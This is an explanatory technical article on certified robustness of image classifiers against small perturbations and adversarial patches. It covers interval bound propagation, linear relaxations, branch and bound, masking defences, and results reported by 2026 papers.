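# Certified robustness for vision models: bound propagation, small receptive fields and masking

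## What a robustness certificate is, and the three ways to get one

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign". Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose labels come with a proof that, on a given picture, no attacker who keeps within stated limits can make the label wrong. The field exists because neural networks are easy to fool. Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate a change to the picture, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network confidently return the wrong label. Stickers can also fool a network. *Short*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues of certified defences against such stickers, opens with a stop sign that a model misclassified as a speed limit sign after researchers attached a few to it.

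### What the attacker may do

A proof can only cover a defined set of alterations, called the threat model. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and A(x) the set of images the attacker can make from x. The attacker may pick any member of A(x), and researchers normally make the worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence around it. They call this a white-box attack.

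Much of the work on certification assumes an attacker who can change the whole image, but only slightly. In an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") perturbation, any or all pixels may change, each by at most a small amount ε. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used an ε of 1/255 for shrunken photographs and up to 0.3 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255.

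An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, is a contiguous region whose pixels the attacker may set to any values. The attacker can usually place it anywhere, including on top of the object that the model has to recognize. The patched image is x' = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x'', where x is the original image, p is a grid with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, x'' holds the patch's contents, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Most papers assume a single square patch and a defender who knows an upper limit on its size, as *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) does. Because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged, a proof against a square also covers every shape that fits inside it.

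In the third threat model, a sparse attacker can set a fixed number k of pixels to any values, and the pixels don't have to touch. Every 2×2 patch is a sparse attack with k = 4, so a sparse attacker is stronger than a patch attacker who controls the same number of pixels. Patch attacks and ℓ∞ perturbations have no such ordering, because a black sticker on a white wall exceeds any small ε limit and a faint tint over the whole picture doesn't fit inside a patch. A proof of robustness to one therefore doesn't cover the other. Rotating the picture generally falls outside all three threat models.

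### Two patch defences that failed

The early patch defences relied on symptoms of an attack and offered no proof of robustness. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) proposed a method based on the observation that pixel values change sharply inside an adversarial patch. The method measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours and rescales the result to a number g between 0 and 1. Only in 15×15 blocks where the average g is above 0.1, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, with λ around 2, which darkens the pixels that differ most from their neighbours. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a patch of 42×42 pixels (about 2% of the image) cut a standard network's accuracy to 11%. With smoothing, Naseer and colleagues reported 70.9%.

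Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, measures how strongly the classifier's error responds to each pixel. It treats an area where strong responses cluster as a possible patch and masks it out.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, ran both defences again with the networks from the original papers. They also kept the original handicap on the attacker, who could place patches only in the corners of the image. As long as the attacker ignored the defence, the published results more or less held up. Then they let him optimise the patch against the network and the defence together. For smoothing, this meant computing gradients (the directions in which to change each pixel) through the smoothing step as well. Watermarking contains a step with no usable gradient, so they ran that step normally in the forward direction and treated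 it as if it did nothing on the way back. This was a known trick. The share of attacked images that the network still got right fell as follows:

| Defence | Attacker | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | optimises through it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
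| Digital watermarking | optimises through it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had tried the same technique on their own defence and found that defence the most resistant of those they compared. They had tested in good faith and still missed the attack. Later heuristics are harder to break, but Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that attackers who know the defence can get past many of them. Making the patch smooth helps an attacker get past defences that use smoothing.

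A stronger attack can also miss adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a standard gradient attack, with 200 steps and ten restarts, could not make the network misclassify at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network classified as a two.

### The guarantee

A certificate does away with the search for attacks. For a defended model F, it is a proof that

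for every x' in A(x), F(x') = y.

All the difficulty sits in "for every". A 5×5 patch on a small colour image of 32×32 pixels can lie in 784 positions, and at each of them its 75 colour values, with 256 levels apiece, allow more than 10^180 different fillings. Nobody can try them all, so the proof has to deal with them in bulk. (Some certificates, such as those from randomized smoothing, hold only with a stated high probability.)

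*SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), states the condition in terms of margins. The margin against another class is the network's score for the true class minus its score for that class. If the smallest margin anywhere in A(x) is above zero for every other class, the label cannot change. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for networks of ordinary size, so most methods calculate a provable lower bound, which is easier. If this bound is positive for every other class, the minimum is too, and the image is certified.

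Suppose the true minimum is 0.4, but the method can only prove that it is above −0.3. The image is safe but gets no certificate. A failed certificate may therefore mean that an attack exists, or only that the bound was too loose. Li and colleagues call a method complete if its failures always mean a real attack, and incomplete otherwise. An incomplete method can leave some images with neither a proof nor a known attack. Chiang and colleagues certified 24.9% of images against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, while the network classified 29.1% correctly under the attack they tried. The gap is about four images in a hundred, but this estimate is rough because the attack figure comes from only 400 images.

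Researchers summarise a defence with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the threat model. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because A(x) contains x itself, so an image that the model misclassifies without an attack cannot count towards certified accuracy.

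Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a warning sign that a test has not found the worst case, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. In the tables of Naseer and colleagues, the digital watermarking defence reaches 52.77% accuracy on clean images and 67.70% on images with a 42×42 patch, so 67.70% cannot be the worst case. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern and explain that watermarking always cuts something out, so when there is no patch, it cuts out part of the object.

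Both numbers come from test images with known labels. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, state that they guarantee nothing about an individual image in the wild, where the true label y is unknown. For such an image, a proof can show at most that the predicted label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label. All its predictions would be certified, but most would be wrong. They add that an image someone has already tampered with can also be certified for the wrong label. This seems a sound warning to people who deploy these systems, but it does not undermine certified accuracy on a test set, where the label has to be correct as well as stable. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, try to extend patch certificates to inputs that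 may already carry a patch, assuming that every input is either a benign image or a patched version of one.

The guarantee above is called certified recovery, meaning that the model returns the correct label even under attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, under which the model must return either y or an alert for every x' in A(x). An attacker then cannot cause a wrong label without an alert, but can trigger alerts on every image, which is a problem for a driverless car because there is no human driver to take over. Of the 19 entries in the 2023 survey's table of defences, seven offer only detection. Their clean accuracy should also be checked, because a false alert on an unattacked image is an error and, according to the survey, three papers wrongly fail to count it as one.

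### Three families of proof

The survey by Xiang and colleagues covers 17 certified defences against patches and finds that each uses one or two of the same three techniques.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the values each neuron can take under the threat model. It starts with the lowest and highest value of every pixel and uses them to calculate limits for the first layer, in the simplest version by interval arithmetic, then for each later layer up to the class scores. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The technique came from work on ℓp attacks, chiefly ℓ∞, where each pixel stays within ε of its original value. Chiang and colleagues extended it to patches in late 2019, producing the first certified patch defence, which is also the only entry under bound propagation in the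 survey. Training took an extremely large amount of computation, the resulting models had poor clean accuracy, and the method did not scale to full-size ImageNet photographs.

The second technique limits how many of a network's features a patch can affect. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, computes a grid of features and combines them into a label. Each feature depends on a region of the input image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this region is 483×483 pixels, larger than a standard 224×224 input, so a small patch almost anywhere in the image falls inside the receptive field of most features. With smaller receptive fields, such as 17×17 pixels, a patch can affect only the features near it, and the designer can count them in advance.

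The last step, secure aggregation, combines the features so that a limited number of corrupted ones cannot change the result. The simplest method is majority voting. Suppose 100 local predictions vote on the label and a patch can reach ten of them. Each of the ten can move from the right class to a wrong one, which narrows the lead by two, so any lead of more than 20 votes is safe. The drawback is that a feature computed from a small region contains little information for classifying the image. According to the survey, defences of this kind reach roughly 50–70% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with more than 80% for undefended networks. This also limits certified accuracy, which cannot exceed clean accuracy.

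Masking is more direct because it covers the patch. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so he prepares a covering mask set, in which at least one mask fully covers each allowed patch position. He applies each mask in turn and classifies each masked image. The first certified defence of this type, Minority Reports (2020), only detected attacks. To see why detection works, suppose that every masked prediction on the clean image is correct, then add any allowed patch. At least one mask hides the patch completely, which leaves exactly the same pixels as the clean image under that mask, so this prediction is still correct. The attacker can corrupt the other predictions but cannot make them all agree on a wrong label, and disagreement raises the alert. Recovery is harder, since the defender must work out which of the disagreeing predictions came from the mask that hid the patch. PatchCleanser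 does this with a second round of masks. Because the masks act on the image, the classifier can be any network, and clean accuracy stays close to that of an undefended model. The drawback is the extra computation, since each image needs dozens of predictions or more.

The families can be combined. PatchGuard++, a detection defence from 2021, computes features with small receptive fields and then moves its masks over the features instead of the pixels, which takes much less computation. ScaleCert, from the same year, also combines small receptive fields with masking. The original PatchGuard masks suspicious features too, but the survey lists it only under small receptive fields, presumably because its proof depends on a patch being able to corrupt only a limited number of features.

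Zhou et al. (2026) divide existing recovery defences against patches into smoothing-based and masking-based ones. The survey lists their smoothing-based examples under small receptive fields, and neither category includes bound propagation. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, bound propagation applies and the other two approaches do not, because a change to every pixel reaches every feature, however small its receptive field, and a mask can hide the change only by hiding the whole image.

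## Interval bounds against small changes to every pixel

An ℓ∞ attacker can set each pixel independently to any value between a lower and an upper limit, so the possible images form a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest kind of bound propagation, carries this box through the network using interval arithmetic. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 how to train networks with IBP, and the best training methods for this threat model still depend on it.

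### Centres and radii

An interval can be written as a centre μ and a radius r, so that the value lies between μ − r and μ + r. At the input, μ is the original image and r equals ε for every pixel.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. For the radius, take one output neuron i. Input j can move by at most r_j, which moves the output by at most |W_ij| r_j. In the worst case all the inputs push in the same direction, so these amounts add up. Together:

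μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. For a single neuron in the first layer these limits are exact, because the attacker really can set each pixel to whichever end pushes that neuron up. Convolutions are linear layers with a particular pattern of weights, so the same formulas apply to them.

The ReLUs between the linear layers replace negative values with zero, so h = max(0, z). The output of a ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input gives the highest. With l = μ − r and u = μ + r, the new interval runs from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Its midpoint is the centre for the next layer, and half its width is the radius. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) point out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that applying the function to the two endpoints also works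 for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

An image is certified if, after the last layer, the lower bound on the true class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score. Verifiers usually bound the difference between two scores directly, by subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from the other before computing the interval. This gives a tighter bound when both scores depend on the same neurons, because the shared part cancels first.

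### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an image of two pixels, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and a network with two hidden neurons:

z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1.

Each goes through a ReLU, which gives h1 and h2. The score of class A is h1 + 0.05 and the score of class B is h2. On the original image, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0, and A is the correct label. The intervals for two values of ε are:

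| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| z1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| z2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Score of A | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| Score of B | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |

At ε = 0.05, the lowest score of A (0.15) is above the highest score of B (0.1), so no attack within the limit can change the label. At ε = 0.1, the test fails because the lowest score of A (0.05) is below the highest score of B (0.2). But the image is still safe, since A beats B by at least 0.05 everywhere in the box, as a case analysis will show later. Intervals can only prove that the margin is above 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15.

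The missing 0.2 comes from the first pixel. A's score is lowest only when x1 is 0.5, and B's score is highest only when x1 is 0.7. No image can have both values, but the interval calculation compares the two scores as if it could.

### Why intervals are loose

The simplest example of this is a network that subtracts a number from itself. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x − x is always 0. But an interval records only its two end points, so interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. It subtracts the highest value from the lowest to get a lower bound of −0.2, and the lowest from the highest to get an upper bound of 0.2.

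For two consecutive linear layers, we can calculate exactly how much IBP overestimates the output radius. The combined layer is W2W1, so the true radius is |W2W1|ε. IBP takes absolute values at each layer and gets |W2||W1|ε, which is never smaller. The two are equal only if, for every pixel and every output, all the paths between them have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Ordinary networks routinely compare overlapping features, for instance by subtracting one edge detector's output from another's, and the excess builds up with depth. After a few layers the boxes are usually too wide to prove anything.

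### Replacing the boxes with lines

Linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the pixels instead of plain numbers, so x − x cancels to zero. Linear layers cause no loss, so any loss comes from the ReLUs. A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u outputs h = z if l ≥ 0 and h = 0 if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, its graph bends between l and u, and no single line can match it.

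For an undecided ReLU, the lowest straight line that stays above the graph joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u):

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on h. CROWN (2018) fixes one such line for each neuron, then works backwards from the margin to the pixels, using each neuron's upper or lower line depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to get the best final bound.

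In the small network at ε = 0.1, only the second ReLU is undecided, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.1. The first never receives a negative input, so h1 = x1 − x2. The margin of A over B is then at least

x1 − x2 + 0.05 − 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.45.

This is lowest at x1 = x2 = 0.5, where it equals −0.05. That bound is tighter than the −0.15 from intervals, but it is still negative, so it doesn't certify the label.

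Choosing the slopes more carefully would not help here. The upper line and the steepest and flattest lower lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. At x1 = x2 = 0.5 the true value of h2 is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.1, and the proof has to hold for the worst of these. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately to a convex shape has this limit, however much computation it uses. To do better, a verifier has to describe several neurons jointly, as the verifier MN-BaB does, or divide the problem into cases.

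### Splitting the undecided ReLUs

If z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and the margin is x1 − x2 + 0.05, which is at least 0.05. If z2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 + x2 − 1 and the margin is 1.05 − 2·x2, which is also at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the image is certified at ε = 0.1.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem in two, and computes new bounds for each half, which are tighter because one ReLU has become linear. It then splits any half without a positive bound again, and continues until every case has a positive bound or one of them contains a real attack. Given unlimited time, the method settles every image, which makes it complete in the sense of Li and colleagues. But n undecided ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a trillion for n = 40. This exponential worst case is probably unavoidable, since the underlying problem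 is NP-complete.

The leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with branching and handles many cases in parallel on a GPU. VNN-COMP, an international competition that compares such verifiers, was held for the sixth time in 2025. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites the competition's report to support the claims that αβ-CROWN is the leading verifier and that hard problems often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

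How hard a network is to certify depends a great deal on how it was trained. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image on networks trained only on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, such a network classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. At ε = 8/255 it certified none. Most of those images may well be safe, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable amount of time. This is why nearly all work on ℓ∞ certificates trains networks to be easier to certify.

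### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. The natural target for robust training is the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any image in the attacker's box can produce. Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to use a lower or upper bound instead.

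Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the image that the attack finds. This can never exceed the worst case, and it may miss it. IBP training errs in the opposite direction. It gives the true class y its lowest possible score l_y and every rival j its highest possible score u_j. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, write the resulting loss as

ln(1 + Σ exp(u_j − l_y)), with the sum over all rivals j.

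If this loss falls below ln 2, about 0.693, every term in the sum is below 1, so each u_j is below l_y and the image is certified. Training on this loss therefore directly optimises for certification. In the small network at ε = 0.1, the loss on the original image is 0.58, the true worst-case loss is 0.67 and the IBP loss is 0.77.

An untrained network's intervals can grow enormously from layer to layer, so training begins with ε at 0 and raises it step by step. Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes over the training images for this, and shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss at the same time. Later work shortened the schedule with better starting weights and a penalty on exploding intervals. Kaulen and colleagues describe a current schedule in which ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and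 colleagues raise ε over 80 of their 160 passes.

Training with IBP lowers clean accuracy. With careful tuning, plain IBP reaches 71.40% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, while an adversarially trained network of the same design gets 88.67% in the experiments of Melis and colleagues. Robustness itself explains little of this gap, because the adversarially trained network also appears robust when attacked. The IBP loss also penalizes the network for slack in the bounds that no attacker can exploit. The easiest way to reduce this slack is to avoid weights that cancel each other, which rules out many useful comparisons between features.

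In most experiments, tighter bounds have worked less well as training losses than looser ones. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that a tighter relaxation makes the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. One exception is CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's lines for the final bound. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned it properly, it certified 60.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 55.99% for plain IBP. At 8/255, it gave its best certified accuracy when training had moved almost entirely to plain intervals by the end.

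### Smaller boxes, attacks and teachers

Newer methods loosen the requirement that the training loss be a true upper bound. SABR, from 2023, first runs an attack to find an adversarial image inside the attacker's box. It then puts a much smaller box around that image, still inside the full one, and propagates intervals only for the small box. In the worked example, suppose the attack ends at (0.52, 0.48) and the small box has a radius of 0.02. A then scores at least 0.05 and B at most 0.04, which gives a loss of 0.69. This is much closer to the true value of 0.67 than the full box's 0.77.

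The small box leaves out most of the images that the attacker can make, so its bound is unsound, as Xu and Singh acknowledge. The certificates are still valid because they don't depend on how training chose the weights. After training, a verifier takes the finished weights and proves robustness over the full box of radius ε. If the training loss was misleading, the verifier certifies fewer images, but it doesn't certify any image wrongly as a result.

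MTL-IBP combines the two substitutes for the worst case in a weighted average, α times the IBP loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss. The best α can be very small. Melis and colleagues use a loss of the same form with α = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. At 8/255 they use 0.5. For very small perturbations, a small IBP weight is enough to keep the network verifiable by branch and bound, and training can rely mostly on the adversarial loss.

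The two newest methods use a teacher, an adversarially trained network that performs well but is almost impossible to certify. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to match its class probabilities on the attacked image to the teacher's on the clean one. This term replaces the adversarial loss, and the IBP term is unchanged. With an ordinary label, the network can always lower the loss by increasing the score difference between the correct class and the others. A teacher that assigns 80% to "dog" and 15% to "cat" sets a finite target for that difference, ln(0.80/0.15), or about 1.7. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

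De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the teacher's features just before the last layer. Over six training runs on TinyImageNet, adding the teacher raised mean clean accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and mean certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy, about one point, was clearly larger than the variation between runs. De Palma considers a robust teacher essential. The teacher's robustness seems to matter less in AD-CERT, where using a teacher trained on clean images lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 only from 35.85% to 35.37%.

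### What the networks achieve

All three 2026 papers mainly use the same network, CNN7, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights and 230,000 ReLUs. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. The first four rows are older methods that Kaulen and colleagues retuned. They list two settings for each method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

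| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
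| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

These numbers are modest. At 8/255, a change that people can barely see, the best of these networks classifies just over half of the clean images correctly and is provably robust on about a third. On TinyImageNet, the guarantee holds for three images in ten against a change of one brightness step per pixel. The largest test is De Palma's, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, where CC-Dist reached 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at 1/255.

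Loose bounds in the final check explain little of this loss. The AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 36.69% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between that figure and the certified 35.84%, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified figure by less than one point. At 2/255 the gap is 3.3 points. More accuracy is lost in training. The teacher for 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 73.55%, almost twenty points higher than its student's.

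The final check takes a lot of computation, so verifiers work in stages. Melis and colleagues first run AutoAttack to discard images for which it finds an attack, then try IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound, each only on the images that the previous stages had not settled. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this took about 73 hours on part of an A100 graphics processor, ten times as long as training. At 8/255, it took about ten hours.

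Kaulen and colleagues also found that the smaller perturbation takes longer to verify, with MTL-IBP averaging 47 seconds per image at 2/255 and 12 seconds at 8/255. They attribute this to branch and bound having more to contribute at the smaller ε. In the original results for MTL-IBP, linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of images at 2/255, and a complete verifier raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255 the increase was from 34.64% to 35.44%. The extra computation is needed only for the proof, and a certified network still makes its predictions in a single ordinary pass.

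### How testing habits changed the ranking

Most papers in this field report one setting for each method, often chosen by hand. Clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other, so the choice of setting can determine which method looks better. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. For every method, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each, varying everything from the learning rate to the length of the ramp-up.

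Much of the apparent progress came from tuning. On TinyImageNet, an earlier benchmark reported certified accuracy of 20.96% for SABR and 27.73% for MTL-IBP. The new search raised these to 28.86% and 30.67%, reducing the gap from nearly seven points to less than two. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of clean accuracy over the best earlier result. No method was best in every setting. At small ε, SABR was generally better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, had settings on the joint front.

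This also affects the newest claims. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet for ReLU networks, 28.19%, but they compare it with the older figure for MTL-IBP. The retuned version is 2.5 points higher. They also ran CC-Dist in their own set-up with hyperparameters chosen for AD-CERT and got 59.80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where De Palma had measured 64.43%. They concede that more tuning might close part of the gap. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise, and by that standard AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 is marginal at both values of ε.

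Researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which overstates the share of new images that would get a certificate. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to keep their figures comparable, but then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning. At 2/255, every front from the second search was worse than the corresponding front from test-set tuning, and at 8/255 almost all were. Holding images back may also have left fewer to train on, which could account for part of the drop. The certificates remain valid, since each is a proof about a particular image.

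A shorter time limit for verification can make fair comparison much faster. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the fronts barely changed, and the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### The ceiling at larger perturbations

Certified accuracy at 8/255 barely varies across the table. The best result of 2026 is half a point above plain IBP, an idea from 2018. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00% and AD-CERT 93.98%. Kaulen and colleagues think IBP-based training has probably reached a barrier on the digits, and they urge researchers to concentrate on larger perturbations, where progress has stalled.

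SortNet, a 2022 design without ReLUs, exceeds the ceiling at 8/255, certifying 40.39% with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its architecture guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the top score leads by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore certified without passing intervals through the layers. De Palma takes such results as a hint that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at perturbations of this size. At smaller perturbations, SortNet falls well behind the newer ReLU methods, certifying 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

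Theory suggests that ReLU networks should benefit from tighter relaxations. A network must keep cancellation low to be certifiable with interval bounds, while a tighter relaxation leaves more freedom in the weights. De Palma cites recent work that finds greater representational power in networks trained with tighter relaxations. So far, the difficulty of minimising the resulting losses has outweighed this benefit, and researchers have begun to look for ways to smooth the losses.

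## Interval bounds against patches: Chiang et al.

Chiang and colleagues presented the first certified defence against patches at ICLR 2020. It uses the same interval arithmetic as IBP and changes only the input box. They start with the patch at one fixed location l. Every pixel inside the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, since the attacker can put anything there. Every other pixel keeps its exact value, an interval of radius zero. Propagating this box gives a lower bound m_j(l) on the margin of the true class over each rival class j.

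The attacker also chooses the location, so the defender repeats the calculation for all of them and keeps the worst result:

m_j = min over all l of m_j(l).

The image gets a certificate if m_j is positive for every rival j. An n×n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible locations in an m×m image, and each location needs its own interval pass. A 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image requires 28² = 784 passes, while a 32×32 patch on a standard 224×224 photograph requires 193² = 37,249. Both patches cover a little over 2% of the image.

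The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how an image can fail certification. Its pixels are x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, class A scores max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.05, and class B scores max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). If the patch is a single pixel covering x1, the interval bounds are at least 0.05 for A's score and at most 0.4 for B's, so the bound on the margin is −0.35. This location is actually safe, because A wins by at least 0.05 whatever x1 is. If the patch covers x2, the bound is −0.55, and a patch can change the prediction, since with x2 = 1, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.6. The worst bound is therefore −0.55, and the image gets no certificate. A real image also gets no certificate if even one of its 784 locations fails.

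Patch intervals are also much wider than those for faint changes. If a first-layer feature depends only on patch pixels, its interval has a radius of half the sum of its absolute weights, about 16 times the radius under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255. Features far from the patch have no uncertainty, at least in the early layers. With 3×3 filters, a 5×5 patch affects a 7×7 block of features in the first layer and a 9×9 block in the second. The uncertainty keeps spreading until the fully connected layers mix it into every class score.

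### Training on a sample of locations

Networks need to be trained to pass such a test, so Chiang and colleagues put the worst margins into the IBP loss, which becomes ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)). On CIFAR-10, the intervals inside the patch grow from zero to full width over the first 121 of 200 epochs. Chiang and colleagues left out the ordinary loss that Gowal and colleagues had mixed in, because it did not improve certified accuracy.

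Computing this loss exactly takes hundreds of interval passes for every training image. The simplest shortcut is to draw a few locations at random and take the worst margins among those. This can miss the worst location and make the loss too low. As with SABR's small boxes, the certificates remain valid because the final check still covers every location.

The second shortcut relies on how few locations determine the loss. Each rival class has one worst location, so at most nine locations matter in a ten-class problem. Chiang and colleagues train a U-net, a network that outputs values for every position in an image, to predict the margins at all locations. They then sample one location per class, favouring low predicted margins, and run interval propagation only there. They also train the U-net on the results.

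The table shows how these shortcuts affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each pair gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The rows for small networks average the results of three designs: a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and convolutional networks with two and four convolutional layers. The large network has five wide convolutional layers and 17 million weights.

| Locations used in training | Network | 2×2 patch | 5×5 patch | GPU hours (2×2, 5×5) |
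|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | small | 50.9 / 39.9 | 33.5 / 22.0 | 56.4, 45.8 |
| 1 random | small | 53.6 / 21.6 | 43.6 / 6.1 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 10 random | small | 51.9 / 35.6 | 38.8 / 18.6 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 10 from the U-net | small | 52.4 / 36.0 | 37.9 / 18.8 | 3.7, 3.7 |
| 20 random | large | 64.4 / 50.8 | 47.8 / 30.3 | 15.8, 15.4 |
| 20 from the U-net | large | 65.8 / 51.9 | 47.6 / 29.6 | 22.4, 23.8 |

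For the same small networks, training on all locations gave the best certified accuracy, three to four points above training on ten random locations. Chiang and colleagues report that it took 30 to 70 times as long. The lower figure comes from handwritten digits, where they seem to have forgotten to count all four graphics cards that the slower method used. The times in their appendix give a factor of about 100 for the digits.

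Chiang and colleagues got better results by using the saved time to train a larger network. They estimated that training it on all locations would take about 360 hours, which was too long for them. With 20 random locations, training took about 15 hours, and the network certified 30.3% of images against 5×5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. The best small network, with four convolutional layers, certified 25.0% after training on all locations. Chiang and colleagues write that the large network improves on the best small one by more than ten points, but the gains in their appendix are 9.3 points against 2×2 patches and 5.3 against 5×5 patches.

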